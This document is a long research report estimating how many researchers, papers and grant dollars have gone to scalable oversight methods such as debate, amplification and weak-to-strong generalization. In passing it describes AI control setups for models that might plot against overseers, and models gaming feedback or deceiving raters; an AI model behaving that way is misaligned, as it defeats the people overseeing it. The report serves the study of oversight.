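# How much money, staff time and computing power has gone into scalable oversight research

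## What is being counted, and the claim that it was wasted

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research on how people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise AI whose outputs they cannot reliably judge unaided. Most of its main proposals date from 2018 or later. AI companies, universities, charities and governments have all put money or staff into this work. Some critics regard that effort as a mistake, but they have said much less about how large it was.

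OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, which announced grants for outside researchers, gives a good example of the difficulty. A model writes a million lines of very complicated code, and a person has to say whether the code is safe to run. At 500 lines an hour, which is quick for careful reading, the person would need 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, to read it all. Working out how the parts interact would take longer still. Automated tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for, and a reviewer who reads only a sample can say little about the rest of the code.

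Developers also train models on human judgements of this kind, so a reviewer's mistakes can shape how the next model behaves, which would be a bigger problem than one bad approval.

### The methods

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a model on human ratings of its answers. A person picks the better of two answers, a separate reward model learns to predict such picks, and the developer then adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) trace the method to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues and note that it began as a safety technique. It also made chatbots much more helpful, which gave companies a commercial reason to use it. The method's weak point is the rater, because if raters cannot tell safe code from code that only looks safe,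 training will favour code that looks safe.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue opposing sides of a question before a weaker judge, and the system that convinces the judge gets the reward. In the code example, one debater might argue that the program is safe, and the other that line 412,007 sends passwords to a stranger. The judge then only has to examine that line and what the debaters say about it. The method assumes that, between equally able opponents, a false claim is harder to defend than to expose.

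Amplification starts from the observation that a person with many AI assistants usually does better than the same person alone. The person might split the code into modules, have an assistant check each one, and combine the reports into a verdict. A new model then learns from the aided person to give such verdicts directly, a step called distillation. Copies of that model become the assistants for the next round, and the cycle repeats. The full name is iterated distillation and amplification, and Delaney and colleagues cite Ajeya Cotra's 2018 summary of Christiano's proposal.

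Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced weak-to-strong generalization in 2023. People will one day stand to superhuman models roughly as a small model now stands to a large one, so the experimenters train a strong model on labels from a weaker one and measure how far it surpasses its teacher. The usual score is the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

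The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right, the ceiling is 80%, and the student gets 75%. The student has gained 15 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, so the score is 0.75. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches the ceiling. Researchers can compute the score only where they have the correct answers, so the experiments approximate but cannot reproduce the situation that worries them, in which those answers are unavailable.

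### The claim and its critics

The claim under test is that effort spent on oversight methods that no company deploys could have done more good elsewhere. It combines a factual claim, that companies do not use the methods, with a comparison based on opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use of the same people, money and computing power.

On the factual half of the claim, Delaney and colleagues wrote in September 2024 that debate and amplification were still too early in development to help with deployed systems. They also expected companies to concentrate on the methods nearest to use, because the benefits come sooner and are more certain. A method that needs several more years of work will go unused whether or not it is a good idea, which limits what one can infer from non-adoption.

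The comparison has more advocates, though they do not agree on the reason. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth accuses most of the field of "streetlighting", after the joke about the drunk who looks for lost keys under the streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (the problem of getting at what a model knows but may not report), correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate. He gets some toy results and feels that he is making progress, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. In Wentworth's view, Bob has made no progress on any problem likely to be a bottleneck.

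This argument does not depend on whether companies use debate. If anything, Wentworth distrusts adoption, since the essay describes a hypothetical company head who picks whichever theory of safety is easiest to reconcile with racing ahead. On that view, a debate system used in every laboratory could be as much of a waste as one that nobody runs. Wentworth openly assumes the essay's main premise. He links to other posts for the case against particular research programmes, and concedes that the easy problems could attract researchers in the way he describes and still be the right ones to work on. The essay therefore offers a mechanism that would explain wasted effort, but relies on other work for evidence that the effort was wasted.

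The forum post *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* argues from nearly the opposite position, that developers should not aim to build AI systems for jobs, such as running a company, that unaided people cannot competently judge. On that view, scalable oversight looks mostly like capabilities research, work that makes AI more capable. The author's main worry, added later, is circularity: people trust the new system because they trusted the assistant that helped them check it, and nobody has yet built the first trustworthy assistant.

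A commenter on the post makes the opportunity-cost argument. The commenter says profit-seeking developers will want superhuman training methods as soon as the problem becomes tractable, so alignment researchers need not work on it now and "ignore other safe alignment research areas". This argument assumes that companies will want the methods, whereas the claim under test assumes that they do not use them. Both could be true of the same method only if companies passed over the early research and later redid the work themselves. Another commenter replies that the alternative is worse. If developers can train ever smarter models only on tasks where the outside world supplies the feedback, this commenter expects catastrophic failures from models that learn to game the measure or to deceive.

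Some people do complain that safety research isn't adopted, but they are talking about technical safety work in general. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues that without regulation only cautious companies adopt safety research, which slows them down and leaves the reckless ones ahead. In the discussion of *I see no meaningful path to impact on safety working as an AI lab researcher*, one participant fears that the insights needed for aligned AI may already exist but that nobody will develop or implement them. Another sees a chance as low as 5% that any such insights would protect people from superintelligence unless development slows down.

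The parts of the claim are all in print, but nobody appears to have put them together for scalable oversight in particular. No published estimate of the wasted effort has turned up either, in dollars or in years of work. The closest large figure is an estimate of the harm done by a publicly released product, not of wasted effort. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* guessed that ChatGPT alone had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. A reply disputes this, arguing that people would soon have noticed what language models could do anyway.

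Research on an oversight method may also be useful even if nobody ever deploys the method. Jacob Pfau, in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on the work of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, says that existing methods are inadequate for scalable oversight. The team starts with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for some use, and breaks it into smaller research problems. In its worked example, which uses debate, one of these problems is how to know that training has settled on the behaviour it rewards and that the model has not avoided trying some kinds of answer. Pfau hopes that the same problems would still matter if another oversight method replaced debate. That is only a hope, and it comes from a team that funds such research, but later work could support it. If researchers studying other methods end up using results from work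 on debate, that work will not have been wasted.

Some people have the opposite complaint. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* describes supervising superhuman systems as a solvable problem that far too few people work on.

### Narrow and broad counts

The amount of effort depends on which research is counted. The narrow count includes debate, amplification, weak-to-strong generalization and closely related methods. The broad count adds RLHF, feedback from AI systems, and other improvements to human feedback. It corresponds roughly to the category that Delaney and colleagues call "enhancing human feedback", which accounted for 39% of the company papers they sorted.

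Several well-known lines of work are borderline cases. In Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022, a model evaluates outputs against a fixed list of principles that people wrote. It would belong in the narrow count if the test were that AI helps to supervise AI, but it mostly fails if the test is that people could not have judged the outputs themselves, because an ordinary reader can tell whether a chatbot has been insulting. The narrow count therefore leaves it out and the broad count includes it.

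AI-written critiques are harder to classify. One model points out flaws in another's answer, and a person reads the criticism before giving a rating. This is close to a debate in which only one side speaks, and a passage quoted in the discussion of *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI safety* lists critiques alongside debate as scalable oversight methods. That is a fair reason to include them in the narrow count. But a company may use the same critic only to speed up raters on code they could have checked unaided, and then the work looks like ordinary improvement of RLHF.

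Process supervision rewards each step of a model's reasoning instead of the final answer alone. Like amplification, it breaks a hard judgement into easy ones. But in its basic form a person rates every step without help, so it belongs only in the broad count.

The choice between the broad and narrow counts affects the claim of waste as well as the total. The broad count includes RLHF and AI feedback, which companies use commercially every day and which Delaney and colleagues describe as reasonably effective at keeping chatbots from offending people. Using it to measure undeployed research would therefore overstate the amount. The claim that the effort was wasted because the methods were not adopted can apply to little beyond the narrow count.

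Headcounts of alignment researchers have the same problem. Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett argued in *PSA* (June 2026) that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, and their short list of those who do included "some debate work" at Google DeepMind. One reply, which also counted research on current models, put the number at a few hundred people. Another questioned the inclusion of debate, arguing that it only generates rewards for training and that much of the practical work left off the list has as good a claim to be there. Nguyen and Barnett said they had no strong opinion on exactly which work to count.

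### People, papers, money and computing power

Measures of money, staff time, computing power and published papers overlap, so adding them together would count the same work several times. For example, OpenAI's programme offered graduate students a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. A single fellow could appear in a headcount as one full-time equivalent, or FTE (the work of one person employed full time), in a grant record as $150,000, in a tally of computing power, and a year later in a count of papers.

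Each measure also has gaps. Delaney and colleagues could not include research that companies kept to themselves, and they gave each paper only one category, so a paper partly about oversight could be counted under another category. Grant records leave out the salaries that companies pay their own staff. The number of papers is a poor guide to how much computing power was used. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* notes that most published debate experiments with language models used old, weak models, which need little computing power.

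The measures should also be kept apart when judging waste, because each resource has different alternative uses. A researcher who leaves debate research might take up interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. A charitable grant could go to almost any cause. Computing power inside a company might otherwise go to training the next product, and whether that would do more good is a very different question from whether interpretability research or another charitable cause would.

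Funding figures also differ in whether they count commitments, meaning money or computing power that someone has promised, or disbursements, meaning what the recipient has received. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* is a request for proposals from the large AI safety funder now called Coefficient Giving, "with plans to fund roughly $40M in grants" over five months, and possibly much more if the applications were good enough. The $40M is a commitment. The amount that reaches researchers may be higher or lower, and may arrive over several years.

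The announced sum usually covers topics other than oversight. Open Philanthropy's request listed 21 research areas, and OpenAI's programme was also open to interpretability and several other subjects. Suppose a funder announces $20 million and pays out $12 million, a quarter of it to oversight projects. Oversight then receives $3 million, or 15% of the announced sum. Promises of computing power need the same adjustment, since chips that a company has set aside for its safety researchers remain a commitment until those researchers can run experiments on them.

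## How many researchers: headcounts and surveys of research agendas

Nobody seems to have published a headcount of scalable oversight researchers. Some authors have counted the people at AI safety organisations, which gives a total for the field but not for oversight. Others have surveyed the field by topic and guessed how many people work on each. Those surveys include oversight methods, but several of the most important entries have a question mark or a blank instead of a number.

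### The size of the field

A 2022 estimate put technical AI safety research at about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs), with another 100 in governance, policy and other non-technical work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), by the same author, updated these figures to about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs. Scalable oversight is technical research, so the relevant total for comparison is 600 FTEs.

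For the update, the author listed 70 technical organisations and estimated the number of staff at each from its team page, LinkedIn and published work, calling each final number "an intuitive guess". Three of the 70 had closed by 2025, and the other 67 had an estimated 604 FTEs in total.

The total in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* depends heavily on which groups the author chose to list. The author included university groups they came across, and counted company staff only on teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. The paper lists 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. These figures exclude engineers who spend only one day a week on safety, and the author acknowledges that there may be many of them.

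Most of the readers who commented on the totals thought they were too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a group at Berkeley, estimated that the center had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 listed. The same researcher objected that the post measured only the number of people at AI safety organisations. Plenty of academics do safety research without calling it that, and many Chinese groups were missing, including some that do use the term.

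Another commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* noticed that its estimates for past years were always revised upward. The 2022 version estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2025 version puts the number for that year above 100. If every recount finds people whom earlier counts missed, the latest count is probably too low as well. The commenter suggested that the true number was 50 to 100% higher, which would raise the estimate from 600 to between 900 and 1,200.

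I would not lean on that correction too hard.

 

Part of the rise comes from a change of method. The 2022 version assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily, while the 2025 version uses each organisation's current headcount for every year since it was founded. As a result, it lists 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. One reader who knew the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in it, while the new series shows about 50, and the author agreed that 50 was too high. The series therefore can't be used to add up the researcher-years spent in the field since 2018.

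The doubling from 300 to 600 is also uncertain because the two counts covered different groups. The 2025 count lists more organisations, which raises its total, but it has no category for people outside them. The 2022 count included about 80 such people, whom the author found by checking everyone who had recently posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research.

No full recount for 2026 has turned up. The circulating total of 1,250 safety researchers adds 150 people at two British programmes to the 2025 technical and non-technical figures. Of those 150, 100 are at the UK AI Security Institute, but the 2025 count already included 75 people there. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts the field's growth at around 20% a year. Extrapolating from that rate would take the 2025 technical count of 600 to a little over 700 by the end of 2026, but nobody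 has checked this projection against a list of names.

None of these totals can be broken down to show how many researchers work on oversight. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives each organisation a single category, so all 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers and all 50 technical staff at the UK institute count as evaluators. Scalable oversight falls into a miscellaneous category, along with research on jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safety training).

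### Estimates for each research agenda

Arb Research's *Shallow review* divides technical safety into about 70 research agendas (clusters of work with similar methods or aims) and gives a rough number of FTEs for most of them. The team spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and says it lacks specialist knowledge of almost all the topics. The 2025 edition covers the year to 30 November 2025. Ten friends in the field read the draft, and the team then asked 50 researchers to quickly check their own areas.

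The methods section explains how the team collected and sorted papers, but not how it estimated staff. A reader from AE Studio found that the company's entry listed three of its papers under titles that do not exist. These errors don't directly affect the staff numbers, but they show that the reviewers missed some mistakes.

Three entries with numbers belong in the narrow count. Arb Research estimates 2 to 20 FTEs for weak-to-strong generalization, and the project's separate page on the topic, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), has the same range. The estimate for "Supervising AIs improving AIs", which covers monitoring models that help train other models, is 1 to 10. The estimate for "Asymptotic guarantees", which covers attempts to prove that a safety method would work given good enough human data, enough training and a large enough model, is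 5 to 10. The UK AI Security Institute funds this last area. Debate has an entry but no estimate.

Adding the three ranges gives:

lowest: 2 + 1 + 5 = 8 FTEs

highest: 20 + 10 + 10 = 40 FTEs

Against a field of 600, that is between about 1% and 7%.

This is the closest figure to a headcount for the narrow count, and it could easily change. It may include some people twice, because Arb Research can list the same person or paper under several agendas. For example, it lists a paper on scaling laws for oversight, led by Joshua Engels, under both weak-to-strong generalization and supervising AIs, and a piece by Geoffrey Irving under both supervising AIs and asymptotic guarantees.

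The missing debate estimate is a bigger problem, although the sum counts part of that work under asymptotic guarantees. That entry lists Pfau, Irving and several others from the UK institute's alignment team, which works on debate, and the debate entry credits the same institute. The sum therefore leaves out mainly debate research at Google DeepMind, along with whatever oversight work Anthropic and OpenAI do under other names.

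If those company teams had 30 FTEs, a number made up for illustration, the total would be 38 to 70, or 6% to 12% of the field. One or two unlisted teams could therefore add as much to the total as everything on the list.

The percentages are also less reliable because the estimate of 600 for the size of the field comes from a different author, who used different rules about whom to count. If the true size is 1,200, then 40 FTEs are about 3% of the field, not 7%.

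It is also hard to know where in a range the true number falls. One of the few checks comes from Alex Altair, who replied to the 2024 edition's estimate of 1 to 10 FTEs for his research project that the average over the year was 2. If the other ranges are similar, the real total is closer to 8 than to 40, but a single small project is weak evidence.

### Three editions compared

The review has appeared every year since 2023. Its authors spent about an hour on each entry in the second edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024). The estimates for oversight and for ordinary post-training are below.

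| Agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment / automated alignment research | "30?" | 10–50 | no entry |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | no entry | 10–50 | 2–20 |
| Supervising AIs improving AIs | 2 | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Google DeepMind's debate and oversight work | "?" | "?" | no estimate |
| Oversight research at Anthropic and New York University | "?" | "?" | no entry |
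| Iterative alignment (RLHF and similar training) | about 1,000 | 1,000+ | over 500 |

In the table, the combined estimate for weak-to-strong generalization and supervising AIs fell from 11–60 FTEs in 2024 to 3–30 in 2025. Some of that drop may reflect a real decline in oversight research, since OpenAI's Superalignment team no longer existed and Arb Research found no named successor to it.

But some of the fall comes from moving people between entries. The weak-to-strong entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* named several Google DeepMind researchers, including Rohin Shah and Zachary Kenton. A year later, neither was in that entry, and Shah was listed under debate, which has no headcount estimate. The 2024 edition also listed Jan Leike under both weak-to-strong generalization and OpenAI's automated alignment research. The estimates are too loose to show whether the number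 of oversight researchers rose or fell.

In 2023 Gavin wrote that the big companies seemed to be "betting the farm on scalable oversight", but the same edition gave no staff estimate for two of the three company efforts it listed. A company can still rest its plans on a method that few of its people are working on yet, particularly if it intends future AI systems to do much of the work.

By these estimates, some other safety topics had more people than oversight in 2025. Arb Research estimates 10 to 100 FTEs for chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It estimates more than 100 for red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its faults, and more than 100 for the filters and monitors that companies put around models in use. Its estimate for AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to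 cause harm, is 5 to 50, which is close to the sum for oversight. There are no figures for the company oversight teams, and including them would change the comparison.

### Why "over 500" fits beside 600

The largest figure in the review is over 500 FTEs "in some sense", for what Arb Research calls iterative alignment. These are mostly members of post-training teams, who use RLHF and similar methods to turn a raw model into a usable product. Few of them can be among the 600 safety researchers in the field total, because that count has only 90 FTEs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta combined. The two figures therefore don't imply that five-sixths of safety researchers work on RLHF.

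The broad count adds three categories to the narrow sum. Arb Research lists 50 to 150 FTEs working on AI-generated training data for alignment and 20 to 50 on the quality of human feedback, which brings the total to 78 to 240 FTEs. Adding iterative alignment raises the minimum to nearly 600, more than ten times the narrow sum. Most of the difference is ordinary product work.

### The main teams

A handful of teams did much of the research, so their sizes would be a useful check. Few of them are public.

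No headcount was found for the OpenAI group that worked on human feedback and debate around 2018. One forum commenter thought OpenAI's alignment team before Superalignment had probably been only 5 to 10 people. That fits the 2022 field count, which first put all of OpenAI's technical safety research at 5 FTEs and was raised to 10 after feedback from readers.

OpenAI's Superalignment team, to which the company promised a fifth of its computing power, is the best documented. The same commenter reported Jan Leike, one of its leaders, as saying that it had about 20 people, and Gavin guessed 30 in 2023. That is small for such a prominent project, but it would still have been a large share of the world's oversight researchers at the time.

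Arb Research lists amplified oversight, Google DeepMind's name for scalable oversight, as one of the company's seven safety teams but doesn't give its size. Google DeepMind had 30 FTEs in all of its technical safety research in the 2025 field count, or more than 40 according to the commenter, and amplified oversight can only be part of that total. Anthropic's Scalable Alignment team, which Leike now leads, is one of 13 safety teams there. Its size isn't given either, and the only figure is 40 FTEs for Anthropic as a whole.

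The best guide to the size of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team is the figure of 5 to 10 full-time equivalents (FTEs) given for the asymptotic guarantees agenda. That entry names seven or eight people, so the range is at least plausible. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 50 technical staff for the institute as a whole.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK institute have 135 technical safety FTEs between them in the 2025 count, which is a rough ceiling on the number doing oversight research there. The actual number must be well below that, because many of the 135 work on interpretability, evaluations or other topics.

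The ceiling depends on who counts as safety staff, though, and definitions vary enormously. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. Olson counted about 200 at OpenAI alone, compared with 15 in the field count.

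Both numbers for OpenAI could be right, since a broad count would include all the teams Arb Research lists there for robustness, model policy and preparedness (testing for dangerous capabilities). As Mentat points out, the total adds OpenAI's 200 to an xAI team of two or three without a definition of what work qualifies. The lower figure is probably the better guide for oversight research, because it is meant to exclude people who don't do technical safety research.

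Arb Research also gives upper limits for safety staff as a share of all employees at five companies: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The limits range from 1% to 5%, which is consistent with Olson's average. Neither source gives the share of safety staff who work on oversight.

The figures suggest that a few dozen people were doing narrow scalable oversight research in 2025. The total could exceed 100 only if the company teams were much larger than the field count implies. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both publicly name teams that do this work, and a total below 10 would leave almost nobody on them.

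That could soon change because Resolution, an American organisation founded in 2026, is aiming for 40 to 80 FTEs. It works mainly on scalable oversight and automated alignment research. If it hires that many people, its headcount will match or exceed the top of the 8 to 40 range for 2025, although some of its staff will work on other things.

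## How much is published: counts of papers

Paper counts are easier to check than headcounts of oversight researchers, which rest largely on guesses about what people work on. Anyone can read a list of titles and dispute how it was sorted. Delaney and colleagues listed 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, covering January 2022 to July 2024. They put 31 of these (39%) under "enhancing human feedback", an average of one a month from the three companies combined.

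### Company papers from 2022 to 2024

A paper qualified if one of the companies published it on its website, or if the first author listed one as an affiliation. Delaney and colleagues searched the websites by hand and used a program to search the preprint server arXiv for titles containing certain safety terms. They usually judged relevance from the title and abstract. They then put each paper in the best-fitting of 11 categories and used a language model to check the sorting.

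These rules leave out some work that most people would call company research. For example, a paper on debate written by a university student with three co-authors from Google DeepMind would count only if the company linked to it. Delaney and colleagues report that DeepMind had published relevant work on multi-agent safety, which deals with risks from AI systems interacting. None of that work met the search criteria, so the category has no papers.

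Delaney and colleagues first reported 61 papers, because faulty code had excluded relevant ones from arXiv. Their corrected version of September 2024 has 80. It still contains an error, since the text credits Anthropic with 12 of "the 17" interpretability papers when that category contains 19.

One reader who knew Google DeepMind's interpretability research well complained that the data missed about half of it. The reader listed seven missing items: three papers, two blog posts, and two more papers that would count only under a wide definition of the topic. Delaney replied that most of them had not come up in either search, and that adding them by hand would treat the companies inconsistently. Including all seven would raise the total to 87 and lower human feedback's share from 39% to 36%. The change is small, but the reader checked only one topic, and the search rules may also have missed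 papers on others.

The same reader also thought the human feedback category was too wide, taking in almost any post-training paper that mentioned aligning something. This is the more serious objection for measuring oversight research, because it means 39% is a broad count.

Delaney and colleagues don't say how many of the 31 papers belong in the narrow count, but the papers they name give a rough minimum of three. Two of these are the OpenAI paper that introduced weak-to-strong generalization and a 2022 paper on measuring progress in scalable oversight, led by Samuel Bowman at Anthropic. Both fit the inclusion rules and come up in the discussion of human feedback, so they are very probably among the 31. The third is an OpenAI paper on prover-verifier games, in which one model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check. Delaney confirmed in a reply that it was in this category.

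Three papers would be 10% of the 31 in the category and 4% of all 80. The true number is probably higher, because the discussion mentions only a few of the 31. If, for illustration, ten were narrow, they would be 32% of the category and 13% of all 80. Even then, the 39% figure would be about three times the share of research on methods that companies don't deploy.

### Removing duplicates from the 2025 list

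A second count comes from Arb Research's 2025 review of the field, whose headings are closer to the narrow definition. The review has about 800 links. It lists 4 outputs under weak-to-strong generalization, 8 under supervising AIs that improve other AIs, and 6 under debate, for a total of 18. The review's web page on these topics, *Make AI solve it*, describes all 18 as papers, but some are blog posts and a few pieces of work are listed twice.

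Counting the scaling-laws paper led by Joshua Engels only once leaves 17. The debate list also has a single link to a sequence of five posts by UK AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, and three of those posts have their own entries. *Prover-Estimator Debate* and a sketch of a safety case based on debate are on the debate list, and *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* is on the supervising-AIs list. Dropping the sequence and keeping these three posts leaves 16. Counting all five posts separately would add the team's research agenda and *Unexploitable search*, bringing the total back to 18.

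Three of the remaining 16 are not really research on an oversight method. They are a talk by Joe Carlsmith on automating alignment research, a proposal by Joshua Clymer and colleagues on minimum safeguards for autonomous AI development, and a blog post on keeping AI aligned while it improves itself. Without them the count is 13. Five of the six debate entries correspond to five different titles. If the sixth also duplicates another entry, the count is 12.

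Some of the same work is also listed under other headings in the review. "Black-box make-AI-solve-it", which covers using existing models to align later ones, has 12 items. Six of them are already among the 13, including *Neural Interactive Proofs* and *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The asymptotic guarantees heading has four items, two of which are UK AISI posts that also appear in the other lists. The five lists have 34 entries in total, but only 24 different pieces of work once the debate sequence is excluded.

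The black-box list also has a paper by Yucheng Zhou and colleagues, on weak-to-strong generalization across several capabilities, that is missing from the weak-to-strong list. Adding it brings the narrow count to 14, or just under 2% of the 800 links. The real share is probably a little higher, because the 800 links also include duplicates. Arb Research heads each list "Some outputs", so the count covers only selected work from one year.

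### Larger databases

A 2026 project covered far more papers and found a higher share for scalable oversight. It used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine-learning conferences. The model classed 2,328 of them as AI safety papers and gave each a single topic. It put 164 of these (7%) under scalable oversight and 657 under interpretability.

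The model classified another 457 papers as alignment training. Together with the 164, they make up 27% of safety papers. This roughly corresponds to the broad count, though the model's categories don't exactly match the ones used here.

The narrow count includes at least 4% of the company papers, about 2% of Arb Research's links and about 7% of the conference papers. The headcounts gave a similar share, 1% to 7% of safety researchers. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sources cover different years and different kinds of publication. Even so, narrow oversight research is unlikely to have been a large part of the field's published work.

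Counts of conference papers also leave out work published elsewhere. Researchers on AI control put a lot of their work into blog posts and preprints, and some oversight researchers do the same, as in the UK AISI sequence. The project found only 9 papers on control in eight years of conferences, while Arb Research lists 22 outputs on control for 2025 alone. Delaney and colleagues found no control papers at the three companies.

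Counts that cover only companies also miss research from universities. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. With help from a language model, they classed 1,178 (12%) as safety and reliability research, of which 795 came from the universities and 383 from the companies.

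Their definition is much wider than Delaney and colleagues', since it includes research on bias and on how AI products behave in everyday use. They use "alignment" to mean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, which is close to the broad count. Their data also build on Delaney and colleagues' list for Anthropic and OpenAI, so the two studies are not independent.

If two of a paper's four authors are from OpenAI, Strauss and colleagues give the company credit for half a paper. Doing this throughout shrinks their sample by about two-fifths. The same adjustment would be useful for oversight papers, which often have long author lists from several institutions, because a simple count can make each institution look more productive than it is.

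An older study shows why oversight research barely appears in large citation databases. For *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), Toner and Acharya searched for safety keywords in a map of scientific literature built at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which groups papers by how they cite one another. They found 42 candidate clusters and kept 13 after reading titles. They then checked a random sample of papers from each and discarded any cluster in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant, which left 8.

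The eight clusters had 15,197 papers in total, but none of the clusters was about scalable oversight. The nearest topic was reward learning, in which a system learns its objective instead of having it specified in advance. Subtracting the robustness and interpretability clusters leaves 4,039 papers on reward learning, of which perhaps as few as 1,600 were relevant to safety, going by the 40% cut-off. RLHF is a kind of reward learning, but so is a good deal of older work that has nothing to do with supervising systems that people can't judge. The figure therefore includes too much even for the broad count. Toner and Acharya also point out that their clusters are not a full sample of safety research.

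*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes the largest recent database devoted only to AI safety papers. The project started with about 350 papers and gathered some 8,000 that cited at least three of them. Anthropic's Claude then read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classified as being about safety. The database has since grown to nearly 4,000 papers. Because the search relied on citations to the original 350, any topic with few papers in that set is probably underrepresented in the database.

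The author does not give a total for oversight, but if the 7% share from the conferences also held for this database, it would contain about 280 oversight papers. That extrapolates from one set of papers to another, but it suggests that the number published since 2020 is more likely in the hundreds than the thousands. The author also judged that most of the 4,000 papers were not substantive, and thought many existed mainly to advance academic careers.

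### What a paper count misses

Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why companies don't publish everything they learn: a safety result may also help competitors build better models, governments may have security concerns, and sometimes nobody wants to spend the time writing a paper. Concern about competitors is especially likely to keep work on human feedback private, because the same methods make products more useful. Interpretability results are easier to release. If so, the 39% share understates the broad category. The effect on debate or amplification is harder to guess, because neither was helping to sell a product.

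Counts can miss published work. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers by title, and found that the share of Anthropic's posts about safety had fallen steadily. A reader pointed out that the analysis left out a separate website where Anthropic puts many of its alignment posts, so some or all of the fall may reflect where the company posted its research. Another reader doubted that public data could show how much of the labs' research is about safety, because companies rarely share the work that improves their leading models.

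Papers also differ enormously in how much work they take. *Ensemble Debates with Local Large Language Models*, which is on Arb Research's debate list, has one author. OpenAI's first weak-to-strong paper had twelve, who could experiment on the company's own models, but both count as one paper each. Finke calls this the biggest fault of the analysis and suggests weighting papers by the number of authors. That would help a little, but it would still treat someone who gave a week of advice the same as someone who spent a year on the experiments.

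Quality is even harder to adjust for. *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* was going to include scores from safety researchers for every paper, so that companies could be compared on more than volume. Its compiler dropped the plan, mainly because it seemed unlikely that enough people would agree to do the scoring.

The labels for similar work also change. Delaney and colleagues describe an AI control experiment in which a weaker, trusted model screens code written by a stronger one and flags anything suspicious for a person to review. They note that this is technically similar to earlier work in which models helped people evaluate other models. The same experiment could be classified as control or oversight, depending on whether its authors write that the stronger model might be plotting against them or that people can't read all the code it produces.

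The oversight count could also rise as the phrase "scalable oversight" becomes more familiar. People working on ordinary human feedback would then have a reason to put it in their abstracts, and a program that sorts papers by abstract would count more oversight research even if nobody had changed what they do. Safety papers at the three conferences rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, though the 2026 data do not yet include NeurIPS. Some of that growth may be relabelling, but we can't tell how much from these counts. One way to find out would be to remove the fashionable terms from a sample of old and new abstracts and have people sort the papers by method alone.

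## Philanthropic grants and requests for proposals

Grant records give an amount, a recipient and usually a date, so they involve less guesswork than staff estimates. They are less clear about what the recipient worked on, because funders often support a whole organisation or announce one total for two dozen projects. Most of the records for scalable oversight come from a single funder, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

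### The Ought grants

The earliest dedicated money went to Ought, a small non-profit that Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford researcher, had just founded. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* gives the purpose as research on deliberation and amplification. Ought went on to study factored cognition, which means splitting a hard question into pieces small enough for separate people or models to answer, then combining the answers. Amplification depends on the same process.

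Ought wanted to build systems that help people evaluate work too complex to evaluate directly (Ought 2020). That is close to a definition of scalable oversight, so Ought's funding belongs in the narrow count. In early 2020 it was still working on a small scale, mostly with human experts.

The table combines Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant with the donations that Ought announced in February 2020.

| Donor | Date | Amount |
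|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | May 2018 | $525,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | November 2019 | $1,000,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | January 2020 | $1,593,333 |
| Paul Christiano | announced February 2020 | $900,000 |
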